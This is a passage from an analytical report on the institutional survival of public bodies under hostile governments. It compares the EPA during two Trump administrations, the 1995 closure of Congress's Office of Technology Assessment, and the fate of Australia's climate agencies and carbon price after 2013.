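| 2026 | $4.16 billion | −54% | $8.82 billion | −3% |

The administration said it wanted to return the agency to its "core statutory mission" and make states and local governments responsible for funding local projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)* (2017). In its 2021 budget, the Office of Management and Budget proposed ending almost 50 programmes that it considered wasteful. One of them paid states to monitor pollution at beaches, which the office argued states could now do on their own.

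Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress when they rejected the 2018 budget request, so the EPA's budget did not depend on a majority friendly to the agency. The agency's legal duties may have helped protect its budget, although the popularity of grants to states could explain much of the result. The workforce shrank only slightly. The EPA counted 14,779 staff in fiscal year 2016 and set a ceiling of 14,172 for 2018 to 2020.

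Policies that rested on presidential orders were easier to remove. Trump used his own orders to revoke Barack Obama's flood standards for federal infrastructure and a ban on drilling in parts of the Arctic and Atlantic, according to *Resilience of environmental policy amidst the rise of conservative populism*. Changing the EPA's binding rules took longer, and the administration often lost in court when it tried to skip steps. The D.C. Circuit struck down a 90-day suspension of methane limits for new oil and gas wells in 2017 and a 20-month delay to a safety rule for chemical plants in 2018.

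The EPA's record was better where it completed the full procedure. *U.S. Court of Appeals Refuses to Put EPA’s Rescission of Obama-Era Methane* (Leopold, Knauss and Broome, 2020) describes how the D.C. Circuit refused in October 2020 to suspend the agency's repeal of methane rules while it heard the case. Congress cancelled most of that repeal under the Congressional Review Act in 2021, after Democrats had won control.

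In the largest climate case, the D.C. Circuit struck down the EPA's weak replacement for Obama's power-plant rule on 19 January 2021, Trump's last full day in office. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2022 and ruled that Obama's approach had gone beyond what the Clean Air Act allowed. Court review had kept the question open until the election, but it eventually narrowed the agency's power.

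### The second Trump administration

The EPA's new administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced 31 deregulatory actions in March 2025. The repeal of the endangerment finding was the most important of these for the agency's legal duties.

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit any pollutant from new vehicles that, in the administrator's judgement, contributes to air pollution that may endanger health or welfare. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act, so the EPA had to decide whether they were dangerous or give a valid scientific reason for not deciding. In 2009 the agency found that they were dangerous. The D.C. Circuit rejected challenges to the finding in 2012 and 2023, according to Skadden's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA’s Repeal* (2026).

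The EPA published its repeal on 18 February 2026, together with the repeal of all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. To justify the repeal, the agency now says that it can regulate only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026) reports that the agency puts the savings from the repeal at more than $1.3 trillion.

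In its 2025 proposal, the EPA had also argued that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding, citing a report by five outside scientists the Energy Department had recruited. A federal court later ruled that the department had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced. The final repeal dropped the argument about uncertain science. But the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) argues that the claim about small emissions is itself a scientific conclusion.

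A repeal on legal grounds could last much longer than one based on scientific doubt. A later administration could reassess the science and issue a new finding. If the courts agree that the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, however, only Congress could restore that authority. The repeal covers vehicles, but similar findings support the EPA's rules for power plants and oil and gas facilities.

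Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued on the day the repeal was published, and 24 states followed in March. An electric-vehicle trade association also sued, which fits the pattern of firms defending rules they have invested in. The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*).

By mid-August the D.C. Circuit had not set a schedule for the main arguments, as Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) complained. In July, most of the challengers had asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They wanted the EPA to redo an analysis it had added after public comment closed. Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) that the court is stalling until a Democrat might take office in 2029. Delay also hurts the challengers, because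 the repeal remains in force. A lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2026) says the administration wants a Supreme Court ruling.

Courts have been less accommodating when the EPA has tried quicker routes. The EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down part of the agency's own 2024 drinking-water limits on PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals. The court refused in January 2026 (*Court Order Denying Motion for Partial Vacatur*, 2026). In a separate case, its judges sounded doubtful about the agency's extension of deadlines for oil and gas companies to cut methane, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

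The administration had more success changing the agency from inside. In July 2025, after a Supreme Court ruling cleared the way for large federal layoffs, Zeldin announced the closure of the Office of Research and Development, the EPA's main science office. He said that its experts would move to the offices that write air and water rules and that the wider reorganisation would save nearly $750 million. A smaller science unit opened inside the administrator's own office. An EPA official later said that administration priorities influenced the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*).

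The EPA's staff fell by 24% in a year, to 12,849 in January 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Hits 40-Year Lows in Staffing*. Almost 2,000 people left at the end of 2025, and the median length of service among those who left was about 30 years.

Congress never approved cuts on this scale. It gave the EPA $8.82 billion for fiscal year 2026, more than twice the request, and told the agency to "maintain staffing levels in order to fulfill the mission and statutory obligations". The law does not specify a number of staff, but the Environmental Protection Network reads it as requiring about 15,500. The EPA says it has the resources it needs and will follow the law.

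### Whether the duties protected the mission

The table shows the EPA's scores on the six survival measures at the end of the first two periods and in 2026. "Full" means close to the level before the hostile period, "partial" means clearly weakened, and "low" means badly damaged. The scores for function and independence are based more on judgement than on counts.

| Measure | March 1983 | January 2021 | 2026 |
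|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Full | Full | Full |
| Budget | Partial: down a fifth before inflation | Full: higher than in 2017 | Full: down 3% |
| Staff and leadership | Low: staff down 17%, top officials gone | Partial: slightly fewer staff | Low: staff down 24%, many experts gone |
| Function | Partial: much less enforcement | Partial: weaker rules, some of which courts struck down | Partial: other duties continue, but no greenhouse gas limits for vehicles |
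| Independence | Low: Dow influenced a scientific report | Partial: political pressure on scientists | Low: main science office closed |
| Published output | Unclear | Partial: climate web pages removed | Partial: fewer papers, missing data |

The 2026 score for published output reflects two changes. EPA scientists had published 61 peer-reviewed papers by 5 May, on pace for just over half the 2024 total, according to Eos' *Number of scientific publications from EPA authors has dropped during Trump administration* (2026). Some of that work began under earlier administrations, so the figure is an imperfect measure of the cuts. Mulkey (2026) reported in *EPA’s cancer-risk data has gone dark* that the EPA had also left its cancer-risk analysis out of its latest air-pollution data.

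Legal duties seem to have protected the EPA as an organisation better than they protected its mission. The agency continued to exist in law throughout and, in the two most recent periods, kept nearly all its budget. Its mission was safer where a statute required a specific rule and someone had the right to sue over it, which is why the administration had trouble postponing methane limits. The duty to regulate greenhouse gases was more vulnerable because it depended on the administrator's judgement.

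Research and staffing had much weaker protection. Congress does not normally set the EPA's staff numbers, so cutting staff breaks no specific limit. A 1981 law requires a separate research and development programme, but the EPA says its new arrangement brings science closer to its decisions. A group that sued over the closure would have to show that the remaining research no longer amounts to a separate programme, which is harder to prove than a missed deadline.

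The EPA denies that it has abandoned its mission. Its spokesperson told Inside Climate News that the previous administration had let hundreds of new-chemical reviews run past their legal deadlines and had left more than 12,000 pesticide reviews and 685 state air-quality plans unfinished. This is a reasonable point about statutory duties, since the agency was missing deadlines when it had more staff, but it explains less well why the EPA needed to lose so many experienced scientists. Some researchers who had been developing ways to detect PFAS now review new chemicals for the market. The agency has a legal limit of 90 days for each of those reviews, while the PFAS research had no comparable deadline.

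## Checking the budget with the case of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress kept funding the EPA even when a president asked it to cut the agency's budget by half. But it stopped funding its own technology advisers at the OTA in 1995, and every attempt to reopen the office since then has failed.

### What the office did and who could use it

In the 1960s many members of Congress felt unable to judge presidents' technical proposals, because most available experts worked for the executive branch. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) identifies the wish for independent advice as the most important reason for creating the OTA. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 required the office to give Congress early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set its policies and chose its director.

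The OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A full assessment took about 18 months and drew on outside experts and interested groups. It set out several policy options and their likely consequences, but did not recommend one. Only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study. This kept the number of requests manageable, but gave most members of Congress no direct way to use the office.

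In fiscal year 1995 the OTA had a budget of about $22 million, less than 1% of legislative branch spending. Sources disagree about the size of its staff. *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, reported 190 employees, but Congress had capped the office's permanent staff at 143 since 1985. The higher figure probably includes contractors. The Congressional Research Service suspects that the office began counting them in 1992, when its reported staff jumped from 143 to 193. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020) also attributes the gap mainly to contractors. The best estimate for 1995 is therefore 143 permanent staff and about 50 other people.

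### How the spending bill closed the office

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, after promising to cut committee staff by a third. In March 1995 Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the subcommittee that funds the legislative branch, said he intended to end the OTA's funding. His counterpart in the House, Ron Packard of California, brought to the floor a bill that gave the office no money. The OTA's defenders now had to find a majority to restore its funding, so Packard did not need to win a separate vote on closing it.

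| Date in 1995 | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House vote to adopt a cheaper version of a rescue amendment, giving the office $15 million inside the Congressional Research Service | Passed, 228–201 |
| 21 June | House vote to add the revised amendment to the bill | Failed, 213–214 |
| 22 June | Second House vote on adding it | Passed, 220–204 |
| 20 July | Senate vote on a similar $15 million rescue | Failed, 45–54 |
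| 27 July | House and Senate negotiators settle the final bill | Money only for closure |

The House voted twice on the revised amendment because Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote. According to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), the leaders agreed to cancel the result and vote again the next day. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican in line to chair the OTA's board, proposed the cheaper version, which would have cut about 50 jobs and a third of the budget. James Billington, the Librarian of Congress, opposed the move because it could have taken money from the library, which houses the Congressional Research Service.

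The Senate vote left the decision to a conference committee of negotiators from both chambers. Members could only accept or reject the committee's bill as a whole, and few would defeat a bill of more than $2 billion to save a $15 million office, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). All but one of the Republicans expected on the committee seemed to oppose the office. The negotiators dropped the House's $15 million and provided $3,615,000 for an orderly shutdown (Congressional Record, 1995).

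President Clinton vetoed the bill in October because Congress had funded itself before finishing most of the other spending bills. On 19 November he signed a replacement that also closed the OTA. By then the office had stopped its normal work. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) reported that the OTA's staff had spent the last months trying to finish 60 to 65 reports, compared with about 50 in a normal year.

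### Why Congress chose this office

The best-supported explanation is that the new majority wanted to cut the legislative branch before cutting others. Graves and Schuman write that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, was looking for an agency to eliminate so that Republicans would have the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere. David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made this argument to a House committee in April 1995, though he also said that the OTA did good and useful work.

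Congress did not need to close the OTA to meet its spending limit. Packard's bill was already $26 million below the limit, and the final version was almost $115 million below, about five times the OTA's budget. The wish for a symbolic cut explains why Republicans wanted to close something, but not why they picked the OTA.

Critics had complained for years that the office was slow. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said its reports often came out after Congress had decided. The OTA's director, Roger Herdman, admitted that this sometimes happened, but said staff offered interim reports and testimony. A majority that cared mainly about speed could have ordered shorter studies.

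Packard's main argument was that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do the same work as the OTA. Members had raised this worry about duplication before the OTA existed. Houghton's plan would have dealt with much of the overlap by merging the office into the Congressional Research Service, but Packard still promised to fight it. The Senate appropriations committee, which voted to close the OTA, wrote that the two bodies had quite different purposes and methods. Duplication looks more like a convenient justification than the real motive.

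Some Republicans also believed that the office favoured Democrats. They particularly resented its sceptical work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. In 1984 the Pentagon asked the OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and the office refused. A Republican congressman was still citing complaints about that work at a hearing in December 2019, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020). But several Republicans who knew the office well, including Houghton and Senators Ted Stevens and Chuck Grassley, defended it. Graves and Schuman think perceived bias played a part but mattered much less than the symbolic cut.

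The OTA was probably singled out for closure mainly because its clientele was so narrow. Most of its requests came through committee chairs, and in January 1995 every committee chair changed party. The new chairs knew little about the OTA, according to its supporters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that the office closed for lack of demand, because too few members ever used it. That needs some qualification, since the OTA received many more requests than it could accept. Those requests came from a small group of people, many of whom had just lost their positions.

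### Whether neutrality left it undefended

*The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the main academic study of the office, by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, connects its closure with the neutrality that had made it respected. After accusations of bias in the 1970s, the OTA's director, John Gibbons, kept it out of partisan fights and refused to endorse legislation. Gibbons told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Both parties came to trust the office, but neither had much reason to fight for it.

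Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) goes further, suggesting that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. It also quotes Bimber's observation that the OTA had a less formal role in policymaking than Congress's other support agencies. The evidence is better for this second, separate claim.

The votes of 1995 suggest that the office had more than a few defenders. In the House, 220 representatives voted to save it, which was more than the number of Democrats, so some Republicans must have voted for it too. Republicans also co-sponsored the effort to save it in the Senate. The defenders may not have cared enough to hold up a whole spending bill, which would fit Bimber's account, but they also had little influence over the committee that wrote the final version.

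The Congressional Budget Office is a useful comparison because it is also nonpartisan and serves Congress. The bill that closed the OTA gave the budget office another $1.1 million and 13 more posts to estimate the costs that new laws would impose on states and others. Congress relies on the budget office's estimates when it considers bills, but no bill had to wait for an OTA report. Neutrality did not endanger the budget office, which suggests that the OTA's main weakness was that it had no routine task that Congress needed.

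Taking sides would probably not have saved the OTA either. The Democratic Study Group, which supplied research to liberal House members, had loyal users in one party, but Gingrich ended its public funding soon after he became Speaker. The comparison is loose because the group was a caucus, not an agency, but a hostile majority has a reason to stop paying for its opponents' research.

### Why the statute did not bring it back

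The 1972 Act is still law, so Congress could reopen the OTA by funding it in a spending bill, but nobody can sue Congress for failing to do so. The office would also need a new board, because Congress has not had one since the mid-1990s. Leaders in both chambers would have to appoint its members, who would then choose a director.

Closing the office also made its budget harder to defend. Before 1995, supporters could ask Congress to continue an existing programme at roughly its old cost. Since then they have had to ask for new money from Congress's limited operating budget, which must also fund members' staff and the other support agencies.

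In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against an amendment from Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, to rebuild some of the lost capacity, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). An amendment to reinstate the office itself failed on the House floor in 2018, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018).

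Supporters came closer in 2019, when the House, by then under Democratic control, passed a bill with $6 million to restart the OTA. The final law gave the OTA nothing and added $40 million to GAO's budget, partly to hire more science and technology staff. Physics Today attributes the result largely to a review that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration. The review recommended strengthening existing agencies, and its panel did not evaluate reopening the OTA. One panel member explained that Congress had chosen not to reopen the office for 25 years, which raised doubts about whether there was support for it.

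The latest attempt is a bill from October 2026 to create a Congressional Office of Technology. The office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks, which responds to the old complaint about slow reports. But Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reported that only one of the bill's five sponsors was a Republican, that it specified no funding, and that Congress had about two months left to pass it.

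### Where the work went

Congress gradually gave technology assessment to GAO, the agency that audits federal spending. It ordered a pilot study in 2001, and GAO published the resulting assessment of biometrics for border security in 2002. By April 2020, GAO had published only 16 technology assessments. Congress had assigned the work mostly through the reports that accompany spending bills and had never written it into GAO's statute.

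In 2019 GAO set up a separate science and technology team. It grew from 49 people that year to 129 in July 2022 (GAO, 2022), nearly as many as the OTA's permanent staff. GAO's *September 2022 Update* (2022) forecast 165 for 2023. The team may have fallen short of that forecast or shrunk since, because GAO as a whole has been losing staff. GAO's acting head told the Senate in April 2026 that its 2027 budget request would support 3,210 full-time posts, about 10% fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024 (Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*).

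The team also does other work, including audits of federal science programmes, so its size overstates how much of the OTA's capacity has returned. By March 2025 it had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and in 2024 it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025).

Being part of a larger agency gives the work some protection, but the team depends on GAO's own budget. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's funding by nearly half, but the proposal failed. Gene Dodaro, GAO's head at the time, had warned that the cut would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs and reverse the effort to build up scientific expertise, MeriTalk reported.

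On the six survival measures, the OTA gets a full score for legal existence, a partial score for function because GAO now does some of the same work, and zero for budget, staff and independence. It stopped publishing in 1995, although its old reports are still available online.

### A defunded body that returned

In 1995 Congress also defunded another advisory body, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which it later revived. The conference brings together agency officials, private lawyers and academics to recommend improvements to federal agencies' procedures, such as those for making rules and settling disputes. Congress had created it by statute in 1964 and, as with the OTA, left the statute in place when it cut off the money. Congress reauthorised the conference in 2004 and 2008 and funded it again in 2009. The conference resumed work in 2010.

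The conference cost much less than the OTA. Its last budget before it closed was about $1.8 million, and Congress restarted it with $1.5 million, a quarter of what the House approved for the OTA in 2019.

The Administrative Conference of the United States also had supporters who kept their influence when Congress changed hands. The American Bar Association campaigned for its return. Antonin Scalia, who had once chaired it, and Stephen Breyer, two Supreme Court justices who often disagreed, testified in its favour in 2004. The OTA had admirers among scientists, but the people who had used it most were committee chairs, whose influence depended on elections.

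The difference in the two bodies' work may also have mattered. Administrative procedure divides the parties less than missile defence does. No other agency had fully taken over the conference's role, while members who opposed reviving the OTA could point to GAO as a substitute.

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences was decisive, but authorisation alone did little for either body. Even the conference, with its low cost and prominent supporters, waited more than four years for new money after it was first reauthorised.

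### Signs that a budget is exposed

A small budget is a warning sign for a public body's survival. Closing the OTA saved very little, but it let the new majority say it had eliminated an entire agency, and few voters or businesses lost money from the closure. The EPA's grants, by contrast, reach every state, so cutting them creates opponents across Congress.

The lack of a separate budget line is also a warning sign. The OTA had its own line, which was easy for Packard to remove, but removing it forced a public debate and several recorded votes. When a body is funded from its parent's general budget, as the US AI Safety Institute was within NIST, the parent's leaders can move its money elsewhere without such a debate, and its supporters may not find out until staff start leaving.

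Dependence on one patron makes both problems worse. All the OTA's money came from a single bill, and the two subcommittee chairmen who drafted that bill wanted to close the agency. A second source of income can help. British agencies that relied less on government appropriations were somewhat less likely to close. A second group of users may also help if its members do not all lose power in the same election.

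A body is also vulnerable if other organisations can plausibly claim to do its work, even if the claim is wrong. In 1995 Packard only had to persuade his colleagues that GAO could do the OTA's job, though GAO took seven years after the OTA closed to publish its first technology assessment. Founders can test for this weakness by asking which decisions would have to wait if the body closed. Congress could pass all its bills without the OTA.

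## Checking a body's defenders with Australia's climate agencies after 2013

The OTA's main users lost their influence when the other party won Congress. Australia is a good test of how much defenders matter, because several bodies there faced the same hostile new government. Between February 2011 and July 2012, a Labor government set up four climate bodies and put a price on carbon emissions. A conservative government that opposed these measures took office in September 2013. It closed one body almost at once and repealed the carbon price ten months later, but the other three bodies outlasted the government.

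### The agreement behind the policy window

Labor had tried to pass an emissions trading scheme in 2009, but the Senate rejected it twice. The Parliament of Australia's *Australian climate change policy to 2015* records that the second defeat came the day after Tony Abbott replaced Malcolm Turnbull as leader of the Liberal Party. Turnbull had reportedly agreed to support an amended scheme. Before the August 2010 election, Labor prime minister Julia Gillard promised there would be no carbon tax under her government.

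The election left Labor with 72 seats in the House of Representatives and the Liberal–National Coalition with 73, both short of the 76 needed to govern, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Minority government*. Gillard therefore needed the support of four of the five remaining members. In an agreement with Labor on 1 September 2010, the Australian Greens promised to vote for the government's budgets and against motions of no confidence. Labor accepted that cutting carbon pollution by 2020 would require a carbon price, and promised a committee to work on it, open only to members of any party who already accepted the need for one.

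Parliament passed the resulting package of 18 bills in November 2011, by 74 votes to 72 in the House and 36 to 32 in the Senate. The agreement that opened the policy window also gave opponents their best line of attack, because Gillard appeared to have broken her promise. Abbott made repeal of the "carbon tax" central to his 2013 campaign.

The table compares the four bodies and the carbon price. Amounts are in Australian dollars.

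| Body or policy | Founding instrument | Money | Main users or beneficiaries | Outcome under the Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Commission | Ministerial decision | About $1.6 million a year | The general public, who received information about climate change | Closed in September 2013, then rebuilt as a charity |
| Climate Change Authority | Statute | About $7 million a year | Ministers, carbon traders and renewable energy firms | Kept in law, but with fewer staff and duties |
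| Clean Energy Finance Corporation | Statute | $10 billion investment fund | Borrowers in energy, farming, property and manufacturing, and their other lenders | Kept investing after the Senate rejected abolition |
| Australian Renewable Energy Agency | Statute | About $3 billion for grants | Researchers and developers of renewable energy | Survived, but lost $500 million in 2016 |
| Carbon price | Statute | Emitters paid $23 a tonne at first | The public in general, with compensation for households | Repealed in July 2014 |

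### A phone call and eleven bills

The Climate Commission had no statute, so the new government could close it without asking Parliament. Eco-Business reported in *Abbott shuts down Climate Commission* that Environment Minister Greg Hunt rang the chief commissioner, Tim Flannery, on a Thursday morning to tell him the commission was over. Within days Flannery relaunched it as the Climate Council. Brittlebank (2013) reported in *Climate Council raises $1m through its fundraising drive in Australia* that about 20,000 people had given $1 million by early October.

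These donors were real defenders, but they could not stop a minister from closing a body he controlled. Their money preserved much of the commission's function and published output and freed the commissioners from ministers. The council still lacked the commission's official standing, and it now depended on the donors.

Abolishing the other bodies and the carbon price required legislation. In November 2013 the government introduced 11 repeal bills, which passed the House easily. Labor and the Greens held 40 of the 76 Senate seats until the end of June 2014 and rejected the whole package. They rejected the bill to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation twice, the second time by 35 votes to 28, as The Canberra Times' *Labor, Greens challenge Tony Abbott to call double dissolution election* reported.

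After the second rejection, Abbott could also have asked for an election for all the seats in both chambers. Australia's constitution allows this when the Senate rejects a bill from the House twice, at least three months apart. He never asked for such an election, and it would have put his own majority at risk.

When newly elected senators took their seats in July 2014, the Coalition had 33 senators and needed 39 votes to pass a bill, so it had to win over six of the eight senators from outside the Coalition, Labor and the Greens. All eight wanted the carbon tax gone, according to *Australian carbon tax repeal fails after surprise vote* (Donald 2014). But three of them belonged to the Palmer United Party, led by the mining businessman Clive Palmer. The party supported repealing the carbon price and opposed abolishing the Climate Change Authority and the finance corporation (Parliament of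 Australia, *Bills Digest no. 3 2014–15*). Together with the 35 Labor and Greens senators, Palmer's three made up half the Senate, which was enough to block abolition because a tied vote defeats a bill.

Palmer's senators helped to vote down the carbon price repeal on 10 July in a dispute over amendments, then supported it a week later, when it passed by 39 votes to 32. The government also tried to abolish the renewable energy agency in its 2014 budget, but the bill to do so never passed the Senate.

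### What happened to the survivors

In September 2013 the treasurer ordered the Clean Energy Finance Corporation to stop investing. The corporation replied that its Act required it to invest, and it kept investing. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation (2014) reports that its portfolio grew from $536 million in August 2013 to about $700 million by June 2014, and that its partners had added more than $1.8 billion by then.

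The corporation could do this because its money, unlike the OTA's, did not depend on a yearly vote. Its Act required $2 billion to go into a special account every July for five years, starting in 2013, so the government needed a new law to stop the payments.

The government still pressured the corporation. Corporate Knights describes letters telling the corporation to prepare to wind down, and quotes its chief executive, Oliver Yates, as saying "They don't have the numbers in the Senate to abolish us". He added that the government's signals made his job much harder. In 2015 ministers also tried to steer the corporation away from wind farms and household solar panels.

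The Climate Change Authority had much less protection. Its main task, advising on pollution limits under the carbon price, ended with the repeal. It lost most of its staff over the next few years but kept some independence. In July 2015 it recommended cutting emissions to 30% below their 2000 level by 2025. The government instead chose a weaker target of 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2030.

Turnbull replaced Abbott as prime minister in September 2015, and the following March he dropped the plan to abolish the finance corporation and the renewable energy agency. Later that year Labor agreed to cut the agency's funding by $500 million, less than the $1.3 billion the government had sought. RenewEconomy's *Five years after carbon price repeal, Australia remains in policy abyss* found all three statutory bodies still in place in 2019.

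Labor returned to power in 2022 and gave the three agencies more to do. A new climate law requires the minister to seek the Climate Change Authority's advice on emissions targets, and in September 2025 the government adopted the authority's recommended target range for 2035. The finance corporation received most of a $20 billion programme for the electricity grid. The renewable energy agency took on large schemes for hydrogen and solar manufacturing. The Climate Council was still funded by donations in 2025.

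No later government has restored the carbon price in its original form. Since 2023, stricter rules have required about 200 of the largest industrial sites to cut their emissions or buy credits, which puts a price on part of their pollution.

### How programmes create their own defenders

Political scientists call a policy's effects on later politics "policy feedback". In the favourable case, a programme gives people money, rights or business, and they organise to protect it, which makes it politically risky to take away. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, describe research by Andrea Campbell which found that Social Security pensions helped to turn older people into the most politically active age group in the United States.

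Patashnik and Zelizer distinguish three ways a policy can build support. It can give people resources, change how they see their interests or their place in society, and draw on institutions that help sustain it. They also describe why policies often fail to build support. For example, the Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing total funding, which left sums too small for anyone to fight over. Congress merged the programme into another funding stream after only a few years.

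Delay can also leave a programme without defenders. The United States began collecting Social Security taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay regular pensions until 1942. The programme's supporters saw the danger, and in 1939 Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940 and made them more generous.

Eric Patashnik's earlier book, *Reforms at Risk* (2008), looks at reforms that serve the general public at the expense of organised groups. These are especially fragile because each winner gains too little to stay interested, while the losers remain angry. Patashnik argues that such reforms last when they break up the old arrangement, including the institutions that upheld it and the interest-group alliances around it. Kelman (2008), who led one of the reforms in the book, a change in US government purchasing, agrees with this diagnosis.

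Two American reforms illustrate the argument. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the closure of the board that had protected them from competition. Airlines that wanted the old rules back no longer had an agency to lobby. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but did not change Congress's procedures for writing tax law. Lobbyists kept their access, and the tax breaks gradually returned.

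Passing a law by a narrow, partisan margin adds to the risk, according to Patashnik and Zelizer, because the losing party has a reason to keep fighting and people may hesitate to invest in arrangements that might not last. Laws passed by wide margins can also be repealed. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to expand Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and paid for it partly with an extra charge on richer pensioners. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum of $800 a year, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

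The theory explains results better than it predicts them. Patashnik and Zelizer admit that researchers know more about what feedback can do than about when it will occur, partly because many chose to study programmes where it had already occurred.

### Why the carbon price fell despite its statute

The carbon price had most of the weaknesses Patashnik describes. Its costs were easy to see, and Legal Planet's *Australia’s repeal of its carbon tax* (2014) argues that the simplicity economists liked also made the price easy for opponents to blame for rising energy bills. The benefit, a slightly smaller rise in global temperatures, was too remote for most voters to notice.

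Labor had tried to create defenders of the carbon price by compensating households with tax cuts and higher pensions, but the compensation did not depend on the price staying in place. Abbott promised to abolish the price and let households keep the tax cuts and pension increases they already had, so they could vote for repeal without expecting to lose money.

The government also ended the carbon price before many firms had a financial stake in keeping it, while coal companies and other large emitters kept their influence. Emitters paid a fixed price from July 2012, and the market in tradable permits was not due to open until July 2015. Companies that had bought permits for future years would have lost money if the government cancelled them, and traders would have lost business.

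Some evidence suggests the outcome might have been different if the carbon price had lasted longer. A Star Tribune commentary, *Why Australia repealed its carbon tax*, says that emissions were falling and public opposition had begun to fade. That is hard to test because Abbott and other conservative leaders attacked the policy throughout. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a backlash from both party leaders and ordinary voters. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, call this kind of process self-undermining feedback, in which a policy strengthens its own opposition.

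The carbon price's statute made some difference. The government closed the Climate Commission with a phone call, but it needed ten months and a new Senate to repeal the carbon price. A statute gives defenders time to act, but the carbon price had too few defenders to use that time.

### What the comparison cannot separate

There is little evidence that the finance corporation survived because its clients fought for it. Only nine of the 195 submissions to the government on the repeal package mentioned the corporation, according to Pyburne and Chowns (2013), in *Bills Digest no. 30 2013–14*, partly because the environment department had not asked for comments on the bill concerning the corporation. The Climate Change Authority, which had no loans to offer, still attracted comments in 57 submissions, though many mentioned it only in passing (Talberg and Loynes (2013), in *Bills Digest no. 25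 2013–14*).

Senator John Madigan of the small Democratic Labour Party provides better evidence. He had voted against the carbon price package in 2011, but he defended the corporation as a "pro-industry development bank" that helped farmers and manufacturers cut their costs. Its benefits gave a critic of the carbon price a reason to support it. But he was only one senator, and the corporation would have survived the votes before July 2014 without him.

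The corporation was also unusually hard to attack as a waste of money. Pyburne (2014), in *Bills Digest no. 54 2013–14*, reported that the government's own estimates showed abolition would worsen its cash balance by about $82 million over four years, because the government would lose interest on the corporation's loans. A different accounting measure showed a gain of $706 million, mainly because it counts much of the cost of a cheap loan when the loan is made.

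In the Australian cases, bodies with a strong founding instrument mostly also had money and beneficiaries. The Climate Commission had no statute, little money and no paying clients, so its closure doesn't show which weakness mattered most. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation was strong in all three respects. The Climate Change Authority is the most useful exception, since it had a statute but a small budget and few committed users. It kept its legal existence, as the corporation did, which suggests that the Senate vote mattered more for legal survival than the number of beneficiaries.

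The two bodies differed more in what they could still do. The corporation kept investing while the authority shrank, which fits the idea that money and clients protect a body's function. But the corporation also received its money automatically by law, through a special account, and that may explain its continued investing better than its clients do.

The makeup of the Senate may explain most of the legal outcomes. If the Coalition had won the seats that went to Palmer's party, the government would have needed only three more votes to abolish all three bodies. The Australia Institute's *Saved by the Bench* credits the result to research that persuaded independent and minor-party senators, including the institute's own work with them. The think tank has an obvious interest in that explanation, and Palmer may have had other reasons for the deal he made. Turnbull may have kept the two funding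 bodies in 2016 because of the support they had built up by then, but he had also been far more sympathetic to climate policy than Abbott.

For a new body, counting supporters is therefore less useful than asking what they would lose if it closed and whether they could block the closure. The Climate Commission's 20,000 donors could not change the minister's decision to close it, while three senators with no formal connection to the finance corporation were enough to save it. Founders should also check whether a successor could close the body but keep the benefits its supporters value, as Abbott did when he repealed the carbon price but kept its household compensation.

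## Checking what can be dismantled without new legislation

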